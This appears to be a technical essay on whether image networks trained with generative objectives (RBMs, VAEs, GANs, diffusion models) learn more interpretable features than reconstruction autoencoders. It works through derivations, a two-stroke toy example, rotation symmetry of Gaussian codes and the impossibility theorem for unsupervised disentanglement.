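# Do networks trained to generate images learn more interpretable features than networks trained to reconstruct them?

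## Reconstruction, generation and what makes a feature interpretable

A neural network that works on images turns each picture into successive layers of numbers. Each number is the activation of a *unit*, a single neuron or channel, and the pattern that a unit responds to or produces is a *feature*. A direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several units, can also have a feature. Training adjusts the network's weights until it scores well on some objective, and the features are whatever patterns helped it do so. Some features are easy to describe, such as an edge at a certain angle or a piece of a pen stroke, but many are not.

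Networks can learn from images without labels using two kinds of objective. A *reconstruction objective* trains a network to encode its input and then reconstruct it from that code. A *generative objective* trains a network to model the distribution of the data, so that it can produce new, realistic samples. One hypothesis is that generative training produces features that people find easier to understand, because generating a plausible image depends on how images are put together, while copying one does not.

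### Autoencoders and the copying problem

An autoencoder consists of two functions. The encoder $f$ maps an input $x$ to a code, and the decoder $g$ maps the code back to an image. In the usual form, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, describe, the encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds an offset and applies a squashing function, $f(x) = s(Wx + b)$. The decoder does much the same with weights of its own. Training minimises the average squared distance between the input and its reconstruction:

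$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(f(x))\|^2$$

This loss does not constrain the form of the code. Vincent and colleagues show that lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reduces uncertainty about the input. The code can hold that information in any arrangement. If it has at least as many variables as the image has pixels, the network can reach zero error by copying each pixel into its own variable, without finding any structure. An invertible mixture of the pixels works equally well. The squashing function does not prevent this, because small enough weights keep the encoder in the range where the function is nearly linear.

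Testing on new images does not expose the problem. Wischik's lecture slides, *autoencoders and generative models*, describe a hypothetical autoencoder that writes pixel $i$ of an image into bit $i$ of a single real number. It reconstructs images outside its training set perfectly, because copying works on any image. The example also shows that the number of code variables is a poor measure of how much the code can hold, since one number with enough digits can store a whole image. Real networks have limited precision and cannot easily pack an image that way, so a narrow code (a *bottleneck*) does restrict them in practice. With a linear encoder and decoder, a bottleneck leads to the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. The individual directions need not be the principal ones, because the loss determines which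 information the code keeps but not how the units divide it.

By the early 2010s, researchers widely accepted that reconstruction alone does not suffice for learning useful representations. Kingma and Welling (2013) call this well known in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) and *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) make the same point before proposing remedies. These statements concern the reconstruction loss alone, but the autoencoders researchers use nearly always have a *regulariser*, an added requirement that narrows the set of solutions that fit the data equally well. It may be a bottleneck, a limit on how many units are active at once, or a penalty on large weights or on a code that changes too much when the input changes slightly. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct is therefore a weak baseline for judging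 generative models.

### The generative objectives

The most direct generative objective is maximum likelihood: choose the model $P$ that gives the training images the highest total log probability, $\sum_n \log P(x_n)$. Probabilities must add up to one, so a model that puts probability on implausible images has less left for real ones. The *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM) is an early network built on this idea. It has a layer of binary pixels and a layer of binary feature detectors, with symmetric weights between the layers and none within them. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, gives its learning rule:

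$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{recon}})$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. The first bracket is how often pixel $i$ and detector $j$ are on together when training images drive the detectors, and the second is the same frequency when the machine's reconstructions drive them. The resulting weights define a probability for every possible binary image. One samples by starting from a random image and alternately updating the detectors and pixels many times.

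The *variational autoencoder* (VAE) keeps the encoder and decoder but makes the code random. For each image the encoder outputs a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, the decoder receives a draw from it, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Kingma and Welling derive this expression as a lower bound on the log probability of the image. The first term is a reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the codes for this image lie from the *prior* $p(z)$, the distribution from which the model draws codes when it generates. With a standard normal prior and a Gaussian code of means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the penalty is

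$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1)$$

The KL penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the code carries no information about the image. Reconstructing an image precisely requires very small standard deviations, which make $-\log\sigma_j^2$ large and so increase the penalty.

The lecture notes *Probabilistic autoencoders* offer an intuition for why codes might be meaningful. Because the code is noisy, the decoder does reliably well only if neighbouring codes give similar images, and the KL term penalises codes that lie in disconnected regions of the space. The notes call this a weak argument by analogy and say that the only real justification for the objective is its probabilistic derivation. That derivation concerns the likelihood of images and does not guarantee that a single code variable will correspond to anything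 a person would name.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has no reconstruction term. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real, and the two train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $P_{\text{data}}(x)/(P_{\text{data}}(x) + P_G(x))$, which is one half everywhere once the two distributions match. The loss never compares a generated image with a particular training image or constrains how the generator uses its noise. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the generator may therefore use the noise in a highly entangled way, so that no single variable matches a recognisable property. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary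 GAN training does not encourage structure.

Denoising takes another route to the same end. Vincent and colleagues keep the autoencoder's loss and change its input. They corrupt each image $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, by adding Gaussian noise, setting a random fraction of pixels to zero, or forcing some pixels to black or white, and then ask for the clean original:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(f(\tilde{x}))\|^2$$

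A network trained to restore a corrupted input can't succeed by copying it, because the copy would still contain the corruption. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) explains how this training relates to generation. The network's correction, which is its output minus its corrupted input, points approximately in the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. A *diffusion model* learns such corrections at many noise levels, from slight to nearly total, and makes a new image by starting from noise and denoising it step by step.

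### A difference of degree

Three of these generators still reconstruct something. The RBM's learning rule uses reconstructed images, the VAE's loss includes a reconstruction term, and a denoiser has to recover the original image from a noisy one. They differ from the plain autoencoder in how much of the image the network has to supply itself.

| Training | What the network starts from | What is missing |
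|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | The whole image | Nothing |
| Denoising autoencoder | A corrupted copy | The removed or altered pixels |
| RBM, when reconstructing | Binary detector states sampled from the image | Detail that those states do not fix |
| VAE | A noisy code | Detail lost to the noise and the KL penalty |
| Diffusion model | The image under light to nearly total noise | From a little to almost everything |
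| GAN | Random noise | The whole image |

A network that only has to restore a small missing part of its input may learn very little about the data. Vincent and colleagues consider inputs whose components come in identical pairs. If one component is hidden, the network can copy the other one in the pair and ignore every other regularity in the data. Hiding a larger fraction at once makes that shortcut unreliable, which is one reason they corrupt many components together. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) shows that denoising with very small Gaussian noise is equivalent to reconstruction plus a penalty on how much the output changes when the input changes.

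A regularised autoencoder may also get part of the benefit that the hypothesis credits to generation, even if it cannot generate anything. In a probabilistic model, the *partition function*, the total that makes probabilities add up to one, prevents the model from rating every image as likely. Bengio and colleagues report an argument that a sparsity penalty has a similar effect in an autoencoder, because it ensures that only a few inputs can have low reconstruction error. If a VAE had clearer features than a plain autoencoder, the cause could be the noise in its code, the limit on information or the match to the prior. An experiment that changed all three together could not show which was responsible.

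### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers call features interpretable for different reasons. The simplest is that a feature looks like something recognizable. Hinton drew the incoming weights of his RBM's detectors as small images, called *filters*, and described some as detectors of parts of strokes in handwritten digits. This method only requires looking at the filters, but their appearance can be misleading.

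A stricter requirement is that people can name the feature or predict when and where it fires. Their answers can be checked. For example, one person might describe a unit as responding to a vertical stroke on the left, and another might use that description to guess which new images will activate it. Features that look recognisable are not always predictable, and vice versa. Some of Hinton's filters resembled fingerprints, and he explained them as encoding the phase and amplitude of high-frequency waves across much of the image. A viewer who didn't know the mathematics would see only a smudge, but the description is exact enough to test.

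In the third sense, which concerns intervention, a feature is interpretable if changing it has the effect its name implies. If a variable is supposed to control the width of a digit, increasing it should widen the digit without changing which digit it is. Chen and colleagues use this test for *disentangled* representations, in which separate variables carry separate properties, such as hair style or the presence of glasses. They vary one part of the *latent code* (the internal variables from which a generator produces its output), hold the rest fixed and look at the images. The test shows what the variable does in the generator, but a person still has to judge whether the change amounts to "width" or "rotation". Unless independent viewers make that judgement too, it is only the researchers' own impression.

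Much of this literature measures something other than interpretability. Vincent and colleagues define a good representation as one that helps a system do better at later tasks, and they mostly judge it by a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is a poor substitute for interpretability in any of the three senses, because a classifier can work well using variables that no person could name.

### The hypothesis and a matched comparison

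The hypothesis is that a network trained to generate data will have a larger share of features that people can understand than one trained to reconstruct it, if both have the same architecture, training data, size and sparsity. The proposed mechanism is regularisation. Many codes reconstruct the data equally well, and training a network to produce realistic samples is supposed to favour codes that follow the structure behind the data. Hinton illustrates this with pictures of a dog, in which position, size, shape and colour account for complicated correlations among the pixels.

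This argument has two steps, and either can fail. First, a generative objective may not favour such variables at all. Chen and colleagues describe the hope that good generators will disentangle automatically, but add that it is easy to build "perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations". Second, structure in the data may not be structure that people care about. Three of Hinton's detectors had sharp black lines because, after the digits had been scaled to a standard size, two pixels more than 20 rows apart could never both be on. A generator of those images has to reproduce that regularity, but it comes from the preparation of the data set and tells us little about handwriting.

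A *matched comparison* would change only the training objective. The two networks would have the same architecture, training images, amount of training, number of units and sparsity. Sparsity matters because a network with fewer active features per image may be easier to read whatever its objective. The researchers would then pick features from both networks by the same rule, ideally at random, and give them to people who do not know which network each came from. They would also have to decide in advance which of the three senses they were measuring.

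Some pairs of models suit this comparison better than others. A plain autoencoder and a denoising one can be identical except that the denoising one receives corrupted input, though the change in objective may itself alter sparsity, and a denoiser trained at one noise level is not a full generator. A VAE and an autoencoder can also share their layers, but the VAE adds both noise and a KL penalty, so a third network with noise and no penalty would help separate their effects. A GAN is harder to match because it has no encoder. Its generator is best compared with an autoencoder's decoder, which also turns a code into an image. No published study appears to have carried out the whole comparison, including having people judge the features.

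Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but between two generative networks. They trained a GAN on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave the generator a ten-way variable $c$ alongside its noise. In a second version, InfoGAN, they subtracted $\lambda I(c; G(z,c))$ from the loss that the generator minimises, which rewards mutual information between $c$ and the image. In InfoGAN, changing $c$ mostly switched from one digit to another, and matching each of its ten values to a digit classified MNIST with 5% error. In the ordinary GAN, the same change had no clear meaning. Since both networks are generative, the difference is due to the added term, and the result counts against any claim that generation by itself gives every input variable a meaning. This evidence is limited, however, because the ordinary generator could ignore $c$ and seems largely to have done so, and a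 variable that hardly affects the image cannot have an interpretable effect on it. Chen and colleagues did not examine the remaining noise variables or the units inside either generator.

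## The case that learning to generate gives features meaning

Chen and colleagues found that a generator's random inputs can lack any clear meaning. The main argument for the hypothesis is instead based on the structure of images. If a few underlying variables explain why pixels vary together, a network that models the images well should come to represent those variables. Hinton made this argument in 2006, in the report that also contains his filter pictures.

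### Hinton's argument from latent variables

A network trained only on labels learns how the label depends on the image and can ignore any other structure in the image. Hinton, whose subject was recognition, considered such training a bad idea when latent variables account for much of that structure. In his dog example, the label has a simpler relation to latent variables such as position and size than to the pixels, so it makes sense to find the variables first, without labels, and attach the labels afterwards. Images also supply far more information than labels. A label for one of ten digits carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while a binary image of 28 × 28 pixels can carry up to 784.

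Hinton compares generation to computer graphics, in which a program turns a description of a scene into an image, and recognition to running that program backwards. One of his training methods, the *wake-sleep algorithm*, trains both directions with separate weights. In the wake phase, real images activate the features through the recognition weights, and the generative weights learn to reproduce each layer from the one above. In the sleep phase, the network produces an image of its own from the top down, and the recognition weights learn to recover the features behind it:

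$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\, s_i (s_j - q_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $s_j$ is the state of feature $j$, which helped produce $s_i$, and $q_j$ is the probability that the recognition weights would turn feature $j$ on.

If a feature trained this way turns on for an image, turning it on during generation should help produce images of that kind. This is close to the third sense of "interpretable", in which changing a feature has the effect its name implies. An autoencoder's decoder also turns features into images, but it is trained only on codes from real images, while the sleep phase also covers combinations of features that the network makes up. A feature can still have a consistent effect that a person couldn't name.

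To test whether generative training helps recognition, Hinton trained layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 feature detectors on MNIST without labels. He trained them one RBM at a time, using each layer's activities as data for the next. He then adjusted the whole network using labels and backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error. Three networks trained this way, with no information about which pixels were neighbours, averaged 1.12% errors on 10,000 test digits, against 1.6% for the best published result with backpropagation alone. A network of the same design that skipped the unsupervised stage, which is a fairer comparison, made 2.27% errors.

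Hinton also trained a network as a joint generative model of images and labels. Its test error was 1.25%, and it did about equally well on training and test images. Hinton states that fitting a generative model constrains the weights far more strongly than fitting a discriminative one, which is the idea behind using generation as a regulariser. He adds that it also wastes much of the network's capacity for discrimination, and he sees the near-absence of overfitting as a sign of this waste.

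The experiments show that generative training can produce useful features, but Hinton did not test whether people could interpret them. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of generation, because none of the networks learned its features by reconstruction alone. Hinton's 2007 review, *Learning multiple layers of representation*, reports that autoencoders with one hidden layer could replace the RBMs in the layer-by-layer stage, and that this gave the best results yet on the most widely used benchmark for handwritten digits. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning about images before learning labels, whichever unsupervised objective is used.

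### Two strokes and a mixed code

A small example shows how a generative objective can favour one code over another when reconstruction does not. Suppose that an image can contain two strokes. Let $s_1$ be 1 if the first stroke is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $s_2$ in the same way for the second. Each stroke appears with probability one half, independently of the other. One network uses $(s_1, s_2)$ as its code, and another uses

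$$b_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, because the same formulas turn the mixed code back into strokes: $s_1 = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $s_2 = (b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt2$. With linear encoders and decoders, the two networks can have weights of the same total squared size, so an ordinary penalty on large weights would not favor either one. The first network is easier to interpret because each variable controls one stroke. In the second, raising $b_1$ darkens both strokes, and raising $b_2$ darkens one while lightening the other.

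Each network can generate images if we draw its two variables independently, each with the frequencies it has in the data. The first network produces the four real images equally often. In the second, $b_1$ takes the values $0$, $1/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and $b_2$ takes the values $-1/\sqrt2$, $0$ and $1/\sqrt2$ with the same probabilities, so half of its samples are impossible images.

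| Strokes $(s_1, s_2)$ | Mixed code $(b_1, b_2)$ | Frequency in the data | Frequency among samples from the mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(0, 0)$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (0, 1) | $(1/\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1) | $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | $(1/\sqrt2, 0)$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5) | $(0, \pm 1/\sqrt2)$ | 0 | 1/8 |
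| (1.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 1.5) | $(\sqrt2, \pm 1/\sqrt2)$ | 0 | 1/8 |

The mixed model gives each real image a probability of 1/8, while the unmixed model gives it 1/4. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the unmixed code by $\log 2$, or one bit, per image. That bit is the mutual information between $b_1$ and $b_2$, which the mixed model loses by drawing them separately.

The penalty comes from requiring the latent variables to be independent. If the second network sampled $b_1$ and $b_2$ jointly, using only the four combinations that occur in the data, it would generate perfectly with the mixed code. Even with independence, a variable may not correspond to a single stroke if the decoder can be complicated. Let $c_1 = s_1$, and let $c_2$ be 1 when exactly one stroke is present. They are independent, each equals 1 half the time, and every sample from them corresponds to a real image, but changing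 $c_1$ alone flips both strokes. A neural network with a hidden layer can produce the images from this code, although a linear decoder can't.

The shape of the distribution matters too. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ were independent normal variables with equal variance, $b_1$ and $b_2$ would be too, and no amount of data could tell the two codes apart. A standard normal prior, the usual choice in a VAE, therefore does not by itself favour the unmixed code. In his review, Hinton distinguishes factor analysis, a linear model with Gaussian causes, from independent components analysis, which allows non-Gaussian ones. He notes that a non-Gaussian version of factor analysis can model how cells early in the visual system develop their preferred patterns.

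The two-stroke example relies on independent causes, and the causes of real images are seldom independent, so it is unclear how far the example carries over to them. According to Hinton, a single layer trained to learn independent causes will generally fail and approximate the data poorly. This is one of his reasons for stacking RBMs, whose features need not be independent across the data set.

### What denoising specifies away from the data

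Denoising offers a version of the argument that does not need independent latent variables. Take a clean image $x$, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $y$, and train a network $D$ to return $x$. The function with the smallest expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average of the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by how likely each one is. The noisy images have density

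$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y; x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx$$

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $y$ multiplies it by $(x - y)/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y; x, \sigma^2 I)\, \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2}\, dx = p_\sigma(y)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ and rearranging gives the best denoiser:

$$D(y) = y + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$$

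The gradient in this formula is the *score*, which points in the direction where the density of noisy images rises fastest. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, use the same formula to estimate the score from a diffusion model's denoiser.

Plain reconstruction only requires a network to reproduce real images, so a network can satisfy it by copying every input, including impossible images. The denoising loss, by contrast, has a single best output for every possible input, because Gaussian noise can move an image anywhere in input space. A network can approach that output only if its corrections reflect which images are plausible.

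In the two-stroke example, this requirement can select the unmixed code. Suppose the strokes do not overlap, and let $y_1$ be the noisy intensity of the first. Its best estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1 \mid y_1] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(2y_1 - 1)/(2\sigma^2)\right)}$$

This is a logistic function centred on 0.5, so the best denoiser is a soft detector for the stroke. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it turns the noisy pair (0.8, 0.1) into about (0.99, 0.00). An autoencoder with two logistic units and a linear decoder can compute this denoiser exactly, but only if each unit responds to one stroke alone. Units that respond to the sum and difference of the strokes cannot reproduce it.

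This is the strongest form of the generative case, because the objective selects the interpretable code without a prior. However, the result depends on the network having one hidden layer and as many units as there are strokes. A deeper network could mix its activations at one layer, unmix them at the next and produce exactly the same image.

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, 2011) shows that training a simple denoising autoencoder is equivalent to matching the score of a particular energy-based model to the score of a *Parzen density estimate*. An energy-based model gives each image a number called its energy and treats low-energy images as more probable. A Parzen density estimate places a Gaussian bump on every training image and averages the bumps. *On Autoencoders and Score Matching for Energy Based Models*, by Swersky, Ranzato and colleagues,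 shows that fitting certain Gaussian energy-based models by score matching amounts to training a particular form of regularised autoencoder. A regularised autoencoder chosen as the reconstruction baseline in an experiment could therefore be a generative model in another form.

The Parzen estimate also exposes a gap in the denoising argument. With a finite set of training images $x_n$, the denoiser that minimises the training loss is

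$$D(y) = \sum_n w_n(y)\, x_n, \qquad w_n(y) \propto \exp\left(-\|y - x_n\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$$

with weights that add up to one. This is an average of the training images that gives the most weight to those nearest $y$. A network that reached this optimum would have memorised the training set, and a diffusion model built from it would generate only copies. It would not need a variable for any stroke or for the position of any dog. A diffusion model that produces new images must therefore have stopped short of this optimum, because of its architecture, its size or the length of its training. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) reviews a line of research on how the form of the network changes what it learns. If these limits are what lead a network to general features, the generative objective deserves only part of the credit.

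### Squared error and pixel variance

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) identify a fault in reconstruction. They describe images by their principal components, which are pixel patterns that each have some variance $\lambda_k$ across the data set. Leaving component $k$ out of a reconstruction adds $\lambda_k$ to the average squared error. An autoencoder with limited capacity therefore minimizes its error by encoding the few patterns with the most variance, even if recognition depends on other patterns.

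To test this, they trained a classifier on filtered photographs from TinyImagenet. It reached 45% test accuracy when the photographs kept only the top components, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom components, which explained 20%. The percentages of variance add up to more than 100 because the two sets of components overlap. The researchers also found that autoencoders learned the top components first and the bottom ones much later in training.

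A second experiment resembles the two-stroke example on a larger scale. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. In each pair, one only reconstructed its input, and the other also predicted the class from its code. For the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Autoencoders can therefore reconstruct images equally well with very different codes. But the extra training signal came from labels, so the experiment does not show that a generative objective would have produced the better code.

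Balestriero and LeCun measure how informative features are by classification accuracy, but more informative features are not always more interpretable. Wang and Pehlevan note that for faces, the components with the most variance capture coarse changes in shape, while those with the least capture fine texture. A coarse change in shape may be easier to describe than a texture that helps a classifier. The misalignment between reconstruction and classification also depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, the two favour much the same components, even when the code has only 20% as many variables as the input. Hinton's isolated digits have no backgrounds, so we may learn little about photographs from his results.

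The criticism also reaches some generators. Balestriero and LeCun count VAEs among the reconstruction methods, and diffusion models use squared error too. The reply on behalf of diffusion is that it applies squared error at many noise levels. If $\mathcal{L}_\sigma$ is the denoising loss at noise level $\sigma$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \int w(\sigma)\, \mathcal{L}_\sigma\, d\sigma$$

where $w(\sigma)$ sets the importance of each level. The effect is easiest to see in a linear denoiser, which does best by multiplying component $k$ of the noisy image by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + \sigma^2)$. The error that remains in that component is $\sigma^2\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + \sigma^2)$. Consider a coarse component with variance 100 and a fine one with variance 1, both with mean zero:

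| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Output | Error in the coarse component | Error in the fine component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The average image | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | A copy of the input | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | Best linear denoiser | 50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | The average image | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | A copy of the input | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Best linear denoiser | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At the high noise level, a network that starts by returning the average image can improve almost only by recovering the coarse component. At the low noise level, the coarse component is already clear in the input, and copying it leaves little error. Nearly all the further improvement, 0.50 out of 0.51, comes from the fine component. By contrast, a plain autoencoder with a single code variable would discard the fine component and lose only 1% of the total variance. The weighting $w(\sigma)$ matters because errors at low noise are small and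 would otherwise count for little in the total.

Spreading the error over noise levels does not remove the preference for coarse structure. Wang and Pehlevan show that, for a linear denoiser with weights $W$, the loss at noise level $\sigma$ equals the plain reconstruction loss plus $\sigma^2\|W\|^2$, a penalty on the size of the weights. The weights for component $k$, which has variance $\lambda_k$, approach their best values at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2 + \lambda_k$, so components with more variance converge sooner. A component with a tenth of the variance takes roughly ten times as long to reach its proper strength in generated images. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this may be why diffusion models get details such as finger joints wrong.

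In their experiments, a deep nonlinear network with fully connected layers learned components in the same order. In convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, many components appeared almost at once. Both kinds of network were trained with a diffusion objective, so this difference comes from the architecture.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder has no effect on how useful the code is for any later classification task. The noise adds the same amount to the variance of every component, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so a narrow code keeps the same components. Hiding parts of the image can change which components the code keeps, and they report that it raised ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74% in *masked autoencoders*, which predict the hidden patches from the visible ones.

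The proof uses Gaussian noise, as diffusion models do, but it covers only linear networks, for which the denoising argument predicts no benefit. A linear denoiser depends on the data only through its mean and covariance, and these do not distinguish the two codes in the stroke example. In both codes, the two variables ($s_1$ and $s_2$, or $b_1$ and $b_2$) are uncorrelated and each have variance 1/4, so the best linear denoiser shrinks them all by the same factor. Only a nonlinear denoiser can use the fact that each stroke is either present or absent, so the proof leaves the question open for nonlinear networks.

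### Later tests of pixel prediction

Masked autoencoders are closer to generative models than plain autoencoders are, since they usually have to fill in 75% of the image. *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, Ghandikota's senior thesis, advised by Balestriero, tests whether their pixel error predicts the quality of their features. It covers 586 training runs on Imagenette that differ in encoder, decoder, learning rate, and the strength and sign of an added classification signal. Among models with nearly the same pixel error, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. Because Ghandikota deliberately varied the classification signal, this range shows how much accuracy can vary at a given pixel error, but it probably overstates how much ordinary training runs differ.

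Part of his explanation also applies to a single denoising step. When an image has many possible completions, squared error rewards the network for predicting their average, so features that distinguish the completions without changing the average do not affect the loss. A diffusion model can still settle on one completion over many steps, as later steps, at lower noise, fill in what earlier steps left undetermined.

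Some critics of reconstruction prefer a third approach, *joint embedding*, which trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same image without producing any pixels. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large vision model trained without labels, cites earlier evidence that predicting learned representations gives higher-level features than predicting pixels. An analysis in *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) favours reconstruction when the irrelevant features of the input are weak, and joint embedding when they are strong enough to obscure the important ones. This is a difficulty for the generative hypothesis, because a generator has to reproduce irrelevant detail that joint embedding can discard. On this analysis, having to produce realistic images could make a network's features worse for later tasks.

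The practical advantage of joint embedding is less settled than the theory might suggest. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes Pixio, a masked autoencoder with three small changes to the standard method, trained on two billion images from the web. It matched or outperformed DINOv3. The weakness that Balestriero and LeCun found in pixel prediction may therefore depend on the amount of data and the details of training. These results, like theirs, concern how useful the features are, not whether people can understand them.

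## The case that other constraints do the work

In several of the examples so far, something besides the generative objective helped determine the features. A model could separate the two strokes because it drew its latent variables independently, or because its denoiser had only one hidden layer. Wang and Pehlevan's diffusion models learned image components in a different order when the architecture changed. The rival view is that constraints like these make features readable, including sparsity, noise, non-negative weights, limited capacity and the architecture itself. On this view, a generative objective helps only when it imposes such a constraint, and an autoencoder or a classifier would benefit as much from the same constraint.

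The two strokes show how this could happen. Suppose an autoencoder has two code units and no offsets, and neither its code nor its decoder weights can be negative. To draw either stroke alone, it needs a unit that adds nothing to the other stroke, because no other unit could subtract what that unit had added. Each unit therefore controls one stroke, even though the network is trained only to reconstruct. A sparsity penalty also favors separate strokes, but weakly. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code variables, it averages 1 per image for the separate strokes and about 1.06 for the mixed code.

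### Rotating a Gaussian code

The rival view also needs an argument that generation alone is not enough. The simplest one concerns generators that draw their latent code $z$ from the standard normal distribution $N(0, I)$, as most VAEs and many GANs do. The density of $z$ depends only on its length, so for any rotation $U$, the rotated code $Uz$ has the same distribution as $z$. Take a generator $G$ and define a second one by

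$$G_U(z) = G(U^\top z)$$

$G$ and $G_U$ produce exactly the same distribution of images, so no test on those images could tell them apart. $G_U$ is also no harder to build. If the first layer of $G$ multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, the first layer of $G_U$ multiplies it by $WU^\top$. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum, so a penalty on squared weights would be the same for both generators.

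Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the log probability of the data does not depend on how the latent code is rotated. The same holds for the lower bound that a VAE maximises, as long as the encoder can output any Gaussian distribution over codes. Their example is a code for faces, in which $a$ is the angle of the head, $s$ the brightness of the skin and $h$ the length of the hair. After one rotation, the first latent variable is $0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h$. The rotated code holds the same information and reconstructs faces equally well, but raising its first variable turns the head, brightens the skin and lengthens the hair at once.

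After a rotation, the individual latent variables no longer have meanings, but some direction in the latent space still turns the head in the image and changes nothing else. Someone who found that direction could use it. The symmetry therefore counts against the claim that training a generator gives each latent variable a meaning, but it does not rule out meaningful directions.

### The impossibility theorem

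A different prior does not solve the problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that for any two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but each variable in $f(z)$ depends on every variable in $z$.

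Their proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each variable by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which makes it a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. This mixes the variables and leaves them independent and normal.
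4. Undo the first two steps, so that the mixed variables have the original distribution.

Suppose there are two uniform variables, and the matrix in the third step takes a scaled sum and difference. The pair (0.9, 0.5) then becomes about (0.82, 0.82), and (0.1, 0.5) becomes about (0.18, 0.18). Changing only the first of the old variables therefore changes both of the new ones.

Any generator that uses $z$ can be replaced by one that uses $f(z)$, which first undoes $f$ and then draws the image as before. Both generate the same images with the same probabilities, so no amount of image data can show which set of variables produced them. If a code learned from images alone is disentangled with respect to one set, it is therefore entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled codes without labels requires an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference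 for some solutions over others. The bias must also suit the data.

### What identifiability requires

This result does not apply to the two-stroke example, because its decoder is linear and its variables are far from Gaussian. The theorem's construction needs a decoder that can undo $f$, and $f$ is nonlinear unless the variables are Gaussian. A linear decoder can only add patterns together, so any alternative variables would have to be weighted combinations of the original ones that are also independent. Rotating independent Gaussian variables with equal variance produces such combinations, but the sum and difference of the two strokes are not independent.

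This is a case of *identifiability*. A class of models is identifiable if any two members that produce the same data have the same latent variables, except for their order and scale. Linear independent component analysis is identifiable when at most one of the sources is Gaussian. The nonlinear version is generally not identifiable, which researchers knew two decades before Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem.

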